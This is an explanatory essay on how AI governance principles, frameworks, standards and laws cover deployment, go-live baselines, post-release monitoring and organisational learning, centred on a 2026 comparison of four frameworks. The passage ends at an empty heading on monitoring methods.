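# How AI governance principles apply to deployment, go-live and learning after release

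## What are AI governance principles, and what phases does an AI system pass through?

AI governance is the set of rules, procedures and values that governments, companies and public agencies use to try to keep the development and use of artificial intelligence lawful and ethical. Much of it starts from principles, which are broad statements of what an AI system and the people responsible for it should respect, such as fairness, transparency or accountability. These statements do not specify how to test whether a principle has been met. For example, a hospital that adopts the principle of robustness for its diagnostic software must still decide how many errors are too many, when to look for them and who must act before it has a requirement that anyone can test.

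Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many of these statements. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Despite this agreement, the guidelines are hard to use because, as the paper puts it, they are often "ill-defined and potentially contradictory". Many principles apply to a system's whole life, not just to its design.

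### The OECD AI Principles

The main international example is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its Council adopted them in May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the same text. The Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. The OECD now counts 47 adherents to the Recommendation.

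The text contains five "values-based" principles and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. Several of the principles address "AI actors", the OECD's term for organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, including those that deploy or operate it.

- **1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Those involved with AI should pursue beneficial outcomes for people and the planet.
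- **1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** AI actors should respect these throughout the lifecycle and put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for human oversight.
- **1.3 Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it affects adversely should have enough information to challenge its output.
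- **1.4 Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.
- **1.5 Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles.

Principle 1.5(c) is the most relevant to what happens after release. Under this principle, AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle" and do so "on an ongoing basis". Assessing a system only once, before launch, is a common shortcut that does not meet this standard. Each actor's responsibility depends on its role, the context and its ability to act. The principle leaves nearly everything else open, including which risks belong to which phase and how much risk is too much. It also sets no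 review frequency, so an agency could claim to comply whether it reviews its system every hour or every three years.

The text is also not law, because it is an OECD Recommendation. OECD Decisions bind member countries, but Recommendations are political commitments that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. The OECD calls on all AI actors to follow the principles, but only governments adhere to the Recommendation, so a company that ignores 1.5(c) isn't breaking a commitment it made.

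### Frameworks, standards and laws

People use "principle", "framework", "standard" and "law" loosely, but the differences matter when determining what a system's owner has to do. For monitoring a system after release, for example, the OECD's principles ask only for ongoing risk management.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organisations can use to structure their governance work. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) reproduces one of its items, MANAGE 4.1, under which organisations should implement monitoring plans that cover user feedback, appeal and override, incident response and change management, though each organisation chooses its own measures.

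A technical standard defines terms, processes or tests precisely enough for different organisations to apply them in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly publish many standards under the label ISO/IEC. One of these, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, covers how to choose tests according to a system's risks and how to document them. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

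A law binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can punish a breach. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system after selling it or putting it into service, a duty called post-market monitoring. The provider is the body that develops the system or markets it under its own name.

These categories overlap somewhat. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard, but it is in effect a framework for how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. Mäntymäki and colleagues rank the outside pressures on an organisation roughly by how binding they are, with hard law first, then principles and guidelines, then stakeholder expectations. They picture the organisation as the neck of an hourglass, which all these demands must pass through to reach any particular system. Even a binding law affects a piece of software only once someone inside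 the organisation has turned it into a procedure.

### The lifecycle in six, seven and eight stages

The OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems divides the lifecycle into six phases. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a government department wanting software that reads incoming letters and sends each one to the right caseworker. The work might go through the phases as follows.

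1. **Plan and design.** The department decides what problem the software should solve and what it must never do, such as delay a letter about a child at risk.
2. **Collect and process data.** Staff gather old letters, with a record of who handled each.
3. **Build the model.** Developers train it on those letters.
4. **Verify and validate.** Testers check it on letters that played no part in the training.
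5. **Deploy.** The department puts the software into its mail-handling system.
6. **Operate and monitor.** The software sorts letters every day, and staff watch for mistakes.

The stages often repeat and need not come in this order. For example, a fault in operation can mean returning to data collection. The OECD also makes a broader distinction between AI "in the lab", before deployment, and AI "in the field", after deployment, and associates them with risk management before and after the fact, respectively.

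The number of stages in the OECD's model has grown from four to seven. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) cites a 2019 version by an OECD expert group with four stages: design, data and modelling; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The six-stage version splits the first of these into three. The current text of the Recommendation adds retirement at the end, and deployment has remained a single stage throughout.

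Other bodies divide the AI life cycle differently. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has eight stages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists seven in *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*.

| Lifecycle | Up to the end of testing | From deployment onwards |
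|---|---|---|
| OECD, six stages (2022) | Plan and design; collect and process data; build and use the model; verify and validate | Deploy; operate and monitor |
| OECD, current Recommendation | Plan and design; collect and process data; build or adapt models; test, evaluate, verify and validate | Make available for use or deploy; operate and monitor; retire or decommission |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Inception; design and development; verification and validation | Deployment; operation and monitoring; continuous validation; re-evaluation; retirement |
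| FDA | Planning and design; gathering and managing data; building and tuning the model; verification and validation | Deployment of the model; operation and monitoring; evaluation of performance in real use |

Five of the eight ISO/IEC stages come after testing, compared with two of the OECD's six. The extra stages separate running a system from judging whether it is still good enough. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024) explains this division for medical software. During operation, the manufacturer keeps the system running at the required level and monitors its safety and clinical performance. During continuous validation and re-evaluation, the manufacturer uses the monitoring data to assess whether the system still achieves its intended clinical performance, and also reviews its own development, operation and maintenance processes.

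ISO/IEC 22989 defines continuous learning as incremental training during the operation phase. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) quotes the final draft of a companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), under which continuous validation "is also applicable in situations without continuous learning", for example to detect drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make the system less reliable. The letter-sorting software could get worse even if nobody changed it, for example if a new welfare benefit brought in letters unlike any in the training data.

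Life-cycle models also differ on when a system's life ends. ISO/IEC 22989 classes replacing a model with a more advanced version as retirement, whereas *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* moves it to maintenance. If replacement counts as retirement, the new version starts a new life cycle and presumably needs a fresh round of checks, but an organisation could more easily argue that the old approval carries over if replacement counts as maintenance.

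### What "deployment" covers

Nearly every lifecycle has a deployment stage, but its scope varies widely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), deployment means only placing a model into a larger decision system, and monitoring is a separate stage. The deployment phase in *Fair by design* (2024) includes installation, user training, use, monitoring, and updating or removing the model. *Evolving AI Risk Management* likewise includes use, operation and monitoring in deployment. In the Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle*, by contrast, integration, deployment and monitoring are three parts of a phase named "operate". A rule about what must happen "at deployment" could therefore apply only while a model is being put in place, or throughout the years it is in use.

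A workable middle definition of deployment is putting a system into real use, including the preparation for it. This covers several events that can be months apart. With the letter-sorting software, a senior official first approves the launch based on tests and impact assessments. Engineers then install the software and connect it to the department's other systems. At the handover into live service, real letters start to pass through the software and the project team hands responsibility to the team that will run the service. The software is then in routine use, and caseworkers come to rely on it and may stop thinking about it. The OECD's list of actors also separates system integrators, who deploy, from system operators, who operate and monitor, but no stage in its lifecycle covers the handover between them.

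Chakraborty proposes making that moment a separate phase, called "Model Activation". Activation is the handover into live service, when staff record the system's normal behaviour as a baseline for later comparison and set the limits beyond which an alarm should sound. For the letter-sorting software, the baseline would include the mix of incoming letters, the routing accuracy, the time a letter takes to reach a caseworker, and any differences in routing between demographic groups. Without a baseline, Chakraborty argues, monitoring becomes "observation without calibration". Staff can learn little from an accuracy of 91 per cent, for example, unless they know whether the system started at 92 or at 98. The FDA illustration lists "comparison with baseline" among the tasks of its last phase, but no earlier phase includes recording a baseline.

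"Activation" was proposed as a term in June 2026 and is not settled usage. Chakraborty, a researcher at the University of Portsmouth, developed it by comparing four governance documents and discussing drafts with UK officials in about six meetings. He has not yet tested it in a live service. The idea is older than the term. ISO/IEC 5338 has a "transition" process between verification and validation, and IT departments have long had procedures for service transition.

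The proposal is also inconsistent about when to record the baseline. In Chakraborty's worked example, staff record the inputs that arrive in the first weeks of live operation. In the formal description of the phase, they do this before launch and measure performance on "live-like" data. Recording the baseline before launch can protect the first real cases, but staff have to guess what will arrive. Waiting for live inputs makes the baseline more accurate, but too late to help anyone whose letter went astray in those first weeks.

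Chakraborty finds that three of the four documents give little guidance on activation, but a document can give little guidance on a phase and still discuss its risks. MIT researchers sorted a collection of governance documents by the OECD's six stages and found that risks come up most often at deployment and operation.

### Two meanings of learning after release

System learning is a change to the system itself after release, through retraining, updates or continuous learning from use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) contrasts a "locked" product for reading medical scans with one that keeps learning. The manufacturer of the learning product describes the planned changes in advance and can then retrain the model on additional data without a new approval, as long as it follows the plan.

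Organisational learning means using findings from operation to change later designs, purchases, rules and other organisations' systems. The software that produced the findings may stay the same. Suppose that, after a change of policy, the letter-sorting software starts to misroute a once-rare type of letter. In Chakraborty's version, the department investigates, updates its list of known risks and its specification for buying software, and passes the lesson to comparable departments.

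An AI system and the organisations that use it can each learn without the other. Engineers might retrain a model within a week, and a neighbouring department might still buy a product with the same weakness a year later. The OECD text covers learning by systems more directly. Since 2023, its definition of an AI system has stated that systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment". It comes closest to covering organisational learning where it recommends that governments foster the sharing of "AI knowledge", a term broad enough to include code, data, training programmes and best practices. That recommendation does not specify who should report a failure or to whom.

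## How much do the main frameworks say about each phase?

The best-known AI governance frameworks describe the work before release in detail, and most of them also cover monitoring. They contain much less about the handover into live service, or about how one organisation's lessons reach another. Chakraborty reached this result by rating four frameworks against four phases of a system's life, and he based his activation proposal on that comparison. Some of his ratings look too harsh, but the source texts mostly support the low ones for activation.

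### The structure of the four frameworks

Chakraborty chose the documents that UK central government departments encounter most often: the OECD AI Principles, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and the UK government's AI Playbook. Only the EU AI Act has legal force. It does not bind the UK, but it does bind British suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU.

The NIST framework divides risk management into four functions, which *Evolving AI Risk Management* describes roughly as follows.

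- **Govern:** organise risk management across the whole organisation.
- **Map:** find out what risks and opportunities a system brings.
- **Measure:** assess those risks and their impacts.
- **Manage:** act to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

Each function has numbered categories, which divide into subcategories. Measure 2, for example, covers evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics, and its subcategory Measure 2.11 covers evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The functions are types of work, not periods of time, so a team can measure bias before launch and every month afterwards. Anyone who rates the framework phase by phase therefore has to decide where each item belongs. Chakraborty, for example, treats Map as a pre-deployment function but notes that organisations should repeat it as the context and the risks change.

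The Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook, the UK government's own operational guidance, in 2025. The Playbook has ten principles, on matters such as lawful use, meaningful human control, openness and skills, and six stages numbered 0 to 5. Stages 0 to 3 run from defining the problem to developing and testing the system. Stage 4 is deployment, with plans for monitoring and incidents, and stage 5 is decommissioning and "knowledge capture". Although four of the six stages come before the system goes live, the Playbook is quite specific about monitoring, with guidance on dashboards, drift detection, logging, periodic re-validation and events that should trigger a new assessment.

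### The 16 ratings

Chakraborty took the version of each framework that was current in May 2026 and assigned each of its articles, principles or functions to one or more of his four phases. He then gave every combination of framework and phase one of four codes, which he defines roughly as follows.

- **Dense:** the framework explicitly prescribes activity at this phase, sets out what form it should take and indicates who is responsible.
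- **Partial:** the framework names the activity without specifying its form, or covers only some of it.
- **Implicit:** the framework does not treat the phase as a distinct activity, but a reader can infer some coverage from its broader provisions.
- **Absent:** no provision reasonably applies to the phase, even implicitly.

He started with three codes and added a fourth to distinguish frameworks that only name an activity from those that prescribe it. His results are below, with "operational response" shortened to "operation" and "closed-loop learning" renamed "organisational learning".

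| Phase | NIST framework | OECD Principles | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Organisational learning | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

The frameworks' coverage is weakest for activation. The EU Act does slightly better than the others because it requires providers to include their post-market monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Chakraborty thinks this "arguably" requires the provider to specify a baseline by the time of activation, but the Act does not prescribe what the plan must contain about a baseline. In the other three frameworks he found nothing that separates setting a baseline from monitoring in general.

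The learning row is nearly as weak. The EU Act is rated "partial" mainly because of its duty to report serious incidents to authorities. The Playbook gets the same rating for its principle of openness and its final stage, and it mentions collecting lessons centrally but doesn't require it. Chakraborty's phase is slightly broader than organisational learning because it includes decisions to retrain a model. But his ratings depend mainly on whether a framework provides a way to share lessons between organisations, and he found no framework that does.

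Staff in the department with the letter-sorting software who read all four documents would find long lists of things to settle before launch and decent advice on watching for drift once the software was running. But they would find no instruction to record the normal mix of letters at the handover, and no set procedure for warning the department next door if the software began to misroute letters about a new benefit.

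### How far the ratings hold up

Chakraborty coded all 16 cells alone. He is also the founder and chief executive of Responsible Systems Ltd, which builds tools for the activation and operation phases of his model. He discloses this in the paper as a "material conflict of interest", since a finding that the frameworks neglect activation supports the case for his company's products. However, the four frameworks are public, he lists the provisions behind each code, and two doctoral supervisors with no role in the company reviewed the manuscript. He recommends that an independent researcher repeat the coding, but nobody appears to have done so yet.

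Readers can check individual cells against the list of provisions. The NIST cells are the most doubtful, and four of the framework's subcategories matter here.

- **Measure 2.4:** organisations should monitor how the system and its components behave in production.
- **Manage 4.1:** they should carry out monitoring plans after deployment. Besides the user feedback, appeals and incident response already mentioned, these plans cover recovery and decommissioning.
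- **Manage 4.2:** they should build measurable activities for continual improvement into system updates, and regularly involve interested parties.
- **Manage 4.3:** they should communicate incidents and errors to the relevant AI actors, including affected communities, and document how they track and respond to them.

Chakraborty's rating of NIST as "implicit" on organisational learning looks too low, given Manage 4.2 and 4.3. Both name an activity and leave its form open, which is how he defines "partial". He chose the lower rating because NIST does not specify coordination between organisations, but the Playbook does not require any either, and he rated the Playbook "partial". His underlying complaint is still fair, because Manage 4.3 covers people with a connection to the system that failed, and that does not obviously include a department running a different product from a different supplier.

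The "partial" for NIST on operation also seems inconsistent with his other ratings. He rated the same framework "dense" before deployment because its subcategories and outcomes give the work an operational form. The monitoring items have subcategories and outcomes too, but he rated them lower because they are less prescriptive than the EU Act's article on post-market monitoring. That compares them with another framework instead of applying his own definition of the code. To be consistent, he would need to raise NIST's rating for operation or lower its rating for pre-deployment. It is difficult to tell which items he weighed because he cites whole functions at a time. One citation runs from Manage 1.1 to 4.4, although the function ends at 4.3.

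Chakraborty's low rating for NIST on activation is better supported. The closest item is probably Measure 2.3, under which organisations should measure performance in conditions similar to those where they will use the system. This resembles the "live-like data" that he wants staff to use for a baseline. However, Measure 2.3 does not require organisations to keep the result as a reference or set alarm limits from it. Measure 2.4 does not mention a baseline either, so a department could follow both and still have no earlier result to compare with next year's accuracy.

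The activation row has a smaller inconsistency. The EU Act gets "partial" because the provider must have a monitoring plan ready in advance. The Playbook's stage 4 also calls for monitoring and incident plans at deployment, yet it gets "implicit". Neither rating is defined by legal force, so the difference can't be justified by the Act being binding and the Playbook not. Correcting this would probably raise the Playbook to "partial", though neither document is informative about baselines.

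The design of Chakraborty's comparison also affects its results. He checked older documents for a phase he had proposed himself, so few were likely to treat it separately. His pre-deployment phase, by contrast, combines work that the OECD's lifecycle divides into four stages, from planning to testing, so more provisions apply to it than to a single moment of handover. A fairer test would rate those four stages separately, and some might then appear to have as little coverage as activation.

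No framework is coded "absent" for any phase, but "implicit" may mean only that a document claims to cover every phase. A framework qualifies for "implicit" if a reader can infer coverage from its "lifecycle framing", and all four frameworks apply to the whole lifecycle in some form. For example, the OECD's single line about managing risk in "each phase" is enough to keep all four of its cells from being coded "absent".

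### Other comparisons from 2026

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring method that would avoid some of these problems. Its five levels range from no provision, through a vague acknowledgement of an issue, to a full specification of who does what. Evaluators score legal force separately. The EU AI Act would receive five out of five for legal force and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance would receive two, whatever the quality of their contents. Evaluators must also mark an item "not scorable" when they can't tell whether a provision exists, and must score independently before discussing their differences. One of the 25 criteria is coverage of the lifecycle, including monitoring, incident response, later modification and decommissioning. However, the method rates a country's whole set of AI policies, and its designers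 have not yet applied it to a complete set, so it offers no alternative scores.

Another 2026 mapping does report results, and they suggest a different conclusion. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) assigns the provisions of NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 to 32 stages in the life of a language model, grouped into data, model, distribution and application layers. NIST's framework is organized by function, the EU AI Act by risk level and role, and ISO/IEC 42001 by the steps of a management cycle, so none of the three follows these stages.

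Batzolis and colleagues then sorted the provisions into those that make an organisation produce evidence, such as documentation, logs or reports, and those that shape decisions, such as which data to use or what a model should be able to do. The evidence-producing provisions cluster in the distribution and application layers, and the decision-shaping ones in the data and model layers. The researchers worry that regulators see least where developers make the most consequential choices, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that governance fades after release.

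The two results are compatible because a framework can require evidence without giving guidance on how to use it. A rule that the letter-sorting software must keep logs would count as an evidence-producing provision late in the lifecycle, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to compare this month's logs with the first month's or to act on the difference. Batzolis and colleagues also used their own judgement to assign provisions to stages, and they built their model to analyse security, not to measure how well each phase is covered.

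Chakraborty leaves ISO/IEC 42001 out of his table because, he argues, UK departments do not use it as a main operational reference. He notes that the standard follows a plan-do-check-act cycle, in which an organisation checks the results of its work and makes changes. By his definitions, that would probably earn at least a "partial" for learning within one organisation. The standard is less likely to help with learning between organisations, since it applies within a single one.

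*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), which compares earlier work on governing AI agents, is more favourable to NIST. Its comparison table rates NIST's supplementary profile for generative AI as strong on both lifecycle risk actions and continuous monitoring. The profile is a separate document with extra actions for one type of AI, so its rating does not apply to the main framework. Still, the rating suggests that a department using all of NIST's material would find more about operation than Chakraborty's table implies.

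### Why mentions of risk peak at deployment

Chakraborty's table covers only four documents, while the MIT analysis covers more than a thousand. It found that mentions of risk peak at deployment and operation. The researchers concluded from this that the early stages, not the late ones, get too little attention.

MIT's material comes from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. MIT used a language model to classify each document by the risks, industries and lifecycle stages it covered, using the OECD's six stages. The documents covered data collection and processing much less than deployment or operation. MIT calls this a "post-hoc framing" of risk and recommends moving some requirements earlier, to the data stage. A few risks,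 including security weaknesses, poor robustness and loss of privacy, appear at all six stages.

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the team chose the model by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small basis for classifying a thousand. Most of the documents are American. In its notes on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the team describes the patterns as "indicative" and reports that systematic validation is still under way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns against relying on the result for "governance failure" because the model does not interpret that category well enough.

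The lifecycle results may exaggerate the gap between the late stages and data collection. According to a summary of MIT's April 2026 report by the newsletter writer learnbydoingwithsteven, the model in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* has trouble telling deployment from operation and monitoring, and tends to apply these stages too broadly. The overuse would widen the gap, but confusing the two stages with each other would matter little here, since both come late and both rank high.

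Even if the peak is real, a document can mention a risk at a phase without specifying what to do there. Suppose a sentence in a bill warns of bias in AI systems that agencies already use. The bill would add to the count for discrimination at the operation stage, but an agency reading it would not know which groups to compare, how often, or what difference should trigger action. Chakraborty's "dense" code requires at least some of that detail.

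*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that governance documents often mention a risk without giving specific measures to address it. The paper uses the MIT classifications of 684 US federal documents, both enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. Each document is scored from 1 to 3 on each of 24 types of risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and a 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it score a 3.

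That study does not break the scores down by phase, so it can't show whether mentions at deployment are shallower than mentions at the data stage. It does show that counting mentions is a poor guide to how much instruction a document contains. The scoring rules could also understate that instruction, because a document that sets up detailed governance structures does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how those structures might fail. A thorough go-live procedure that never discusses risk in general terms might therefore score badly.

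The studies also compare different things. MIT compares the late stages with data collection, whereas Chakraborty compares the late phases with everything before release. The OECD's six stages include no separate step for activation or organisational learning, so MIT's analysis could not have found a gap at either. Both studies cover operation and largely agree on it. Chakraborty rated two of his four frameworks "dense" on operation and none lower than "partial". Monitoring gets plenty of attention, at least on paper, so the common claim that governance stops at release is too broad. The clearer gaps are in setting a baseline at go-live and in passing lessons on.

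### Tools for deployment and monitoring

A department that wants to follow a framework also needs practical tools, such as checklists, software and audit methods. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed the available tools. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus with many combinations of terms and kept the top 100 papers from each search. After removing duplicates they had 1,313 papers, of which 416 were relevant. They added tools from five earlier reviews, then kept the 226 tools that offered a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire, and had a clear purpose in responsible AI.

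The researchers then checked whether each tool's creators had tested its usability or effectiveness in any way before publication. A pilot in a real organisation counted as validation, but so did a test of the code or a hypothetical case study. Even by this low standard, only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3 per cent) had been validated. The paper gives the number without validation as 151, but that would bring the total to 233. The correct number is presumably 144, which matches the 63.7 per cent that the paper also reports.

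The table shows how many of the 82 validated tools address each stage. These counts are calculated from the published percentages, and a tool can be counted at more than one stage.

| Stage | Share of validated tools | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% | 14 |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% | 27 |
| Data collection | 50.0% | 41 |
| Data processing | 53.7% | 44 |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | 49 |
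| Testing | 47.6% | 39 |
| Validation | 51.2% | 42 |
| Deployment | 23.2% | 19 |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | 22 |

Validated tools are concentrated in the technical middle of the AI lifecycle. Deployment and monitoring each have fewer than half as many as statistical modelling. The value proposition stage, when an organisation decides whether to use AI for the problem at all, has the fewest. Only two validated tools, an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, cover every stage.

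The review is more reliable than Chakraborty's comparison in one respect, because two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset of the tools and their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles, where 1 is perfect). They then divided up the rest.

Some of the review's rules probably make the late stages seem to have fewer tools than they do. Kuehnert and colleagues classified tools by the stage they address, not the stage at which people use them. Model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and limits, therefore count under statistical modelling, even though users may read them long after launch. The review also uses the narrowest meaning of deployment described earlier, which is fitting a model into a larger decision system. It included only tools designed for responsible AI, so it would tend to miss the general-purpose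 software that engineering teams already use to detect drift and log errors.

Those rules explain less about who the tools are for. Of the validated tools, 78 per cent are for developers, compared with 11 per cent for end-users and just under 10 per cent for the communities that a system affects. The few tools for affected communities mostly concern monitoring, so these people tend to get a way to raise problems only once the system is in use. In the letter-sorting case, the caseworkers and the people who wrote in would be among the first to notice a misdirected letter, but they have the fewest validated tools for reporting it.

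## Why are the phases after development left so vague?

The main frameworks cover monitoring fairly well but neglect the handover into live service and the sharing of lessons between organisations. Any explanation has to account for this difference. Writers on AI governance have suggested several causes, including the politics of agreeing on a text and the state of measurement science. Some of these explain why principles are vague in general, but not why they are vaguer about the later phases.

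### Wording that many parties can accept

Principles are vague partly because many parties have to agree on them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the search for shared values tends towards abstraction because the interests involved vary so much. Companies, governments and campaigners can all support "fairness" because each can read its own meaning into the word. Philosophers call such ideas "essentially contested concepts" because people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways. The conflict appears only when someone applies the word to a real system. For the letter-sorting software, fairness could mean equal error rates for all groups of letter-writers or the fewest errors for the people in greatest need, and the department may not be able to achieve both.

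Mittelstadt compares AI with medicine, which also works from a short list of broad principles. He finds four things in medicine that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, with a legal duty to act in the patient's interest
- a long professional history and settled norms of good conduct
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional penalties for people who fall short

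Doctors rarely apply the principles directly. They work within hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees, medical boards and professional societies helped shape. AI developers have no comparable institutions and must interpret the principles for themselves. Mittelstadt wrote this before the EU AI Act, which supplies some of the missing legal penalties.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found much the same mixture of agreement and disagreement when they reviewed 84 sets of guidelines. Even transparency, the most common principle, is missing from 11 of them. The documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. They rarely define responsibility, and they differ on whether it belongs to developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". They also don't make clear who should enforce the principles.

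This explains why the principles are vague in general, but not why they are vaguer about the later phases. "Fairness" is just as contested during design as in a system's third year of use, yet drafters have written detailed guidance for design. Mittelstadt's argument does suggest an indirect reason. If developers do most of the interpreting, the detail they add will probably concern their own work, which mostly happens before release. That would fit the finding by Kuehnert and colleagues that most validated tools are for developers. Mittelstadt also points out that developers may never see the effects of their choices, whereas the effects of a doctor's decision are often immediate.

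The later phases may also be vague because of who the guidelines are written for. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 13 name no audience. The review sorts the rest into groups such as the public sector, the private sector, developers and researchers. It has no group specifically for organisations that use AI systems built by others, although these organisations do most of the work at go-live and afterwards.

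### Approval before sale

Product-safety law relies heavily on checking goods before they reach buyers, and the EU AI Act follows this model. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check that it meets the legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Act as a regulation of "systems placed on the market", with duties that attach to a system's design, data, documentation and oversight. The paper considers a health system in India that schedules and places orders without a human. If the Act applied there, the deployer (the organisation using the system) could comply by being able to stop it. The Act would not settle whether the system should have been allowed to place orders at all.

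The same logic applies to older systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It confirms that a provider who lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore switch on its own copy of a hiring system in 2029, with applicants quite unlike the first customer's, and the system would still count as an old product.

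Under a law that works this way, there is little reason to treat each customer's go-live as a separate event, which helps explain why the Act contains so little about baselines. But the product-law model explains little else about the vagueness, because the Act is the only one of the four frameworks in Chakraborty's comparison that follows it, and none of the others scored higher in any phase after release. The OECD principles and the NIST framework have no approval step, and he rated them lower than the Act on activation.

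Voluntary certification doesn't fit the explanation well either. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) examines an OECD review of schemes that award trust or quality marks to AI. These schemes most often address the "verify and validate" and "operate and monitor" stages, and pay less attention to planning and design. The paper sees this as a sign that AI ethics has been too reactive. The emphasis is not surprising, because a certifier needs a finished system to inspect, but it shows that a scheme built around approval can still cover operation.

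### Knowledge divided between provider and deployer

Judging whether a system has got worse requires knowing how the developers built and tested it, which the provider knows, and what it encounters in daily use, which the deployer is better placed to see. The supplier of the letter-sorting software may never see a real letter, and the department may not know which kinds of letter the supplier used in its tests.

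The AI Act divides the work along similar lines. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight, monitor the system in use, keep the logs they control and report certain risks and incidents. The provider runs the post-market monitoring system using data that "may be provided by deployers", so Article 72 does not itself guarantee that the provider will receive any data from them. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider first and then the authorities. *The Law of Stop* recommends informing both at the same time and giving deployers access to the provider's testing and validation records.

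A similar gap exists further up the supply chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) considers companies that build hiring software on top of another company's general-purpose language model. The model's developer owes its full technical documentation only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The company building the hiring software gets less information, even though it must show that the finished product complies. The paper finds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't close this gap. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the parties to settle such matters in a written agreement, and the Omnibus made breaches of that article punishable by a fine.

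Providers of AI hiring systems find it especially hard to check for discrimination on their own. According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), they must monitor for bias after release, but they need recruiters' data to do it, and some of that data is sensitive under privacy law. The paper develops protocols for multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records.

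The Omnibus has since made part of this easier. A new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. A recruiter could therefore check its own results by ethnicity, but could not use Article 4a to send the underlying records to the provider. The article also states that it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

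This division of knowledge probably explains the weak coverage of activation and organisational learning better than product law does. A baseline needs information from both sides, and a warning to another department has to come from someone with no duty to it. Developers can also see the later phases as someone else's responsibility. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute, one of whom said that "whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control".

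However, the UK's AI Playbook is a problem for this explanation. It is written for government departments, which control their own go-live, so it would be clear who had to follow a rule about recording a baseline. Chakraborty found no such rule. The AI Act also shows that drafters can give separate duties to separate parties when they want to.

### Immature methods for monitoring

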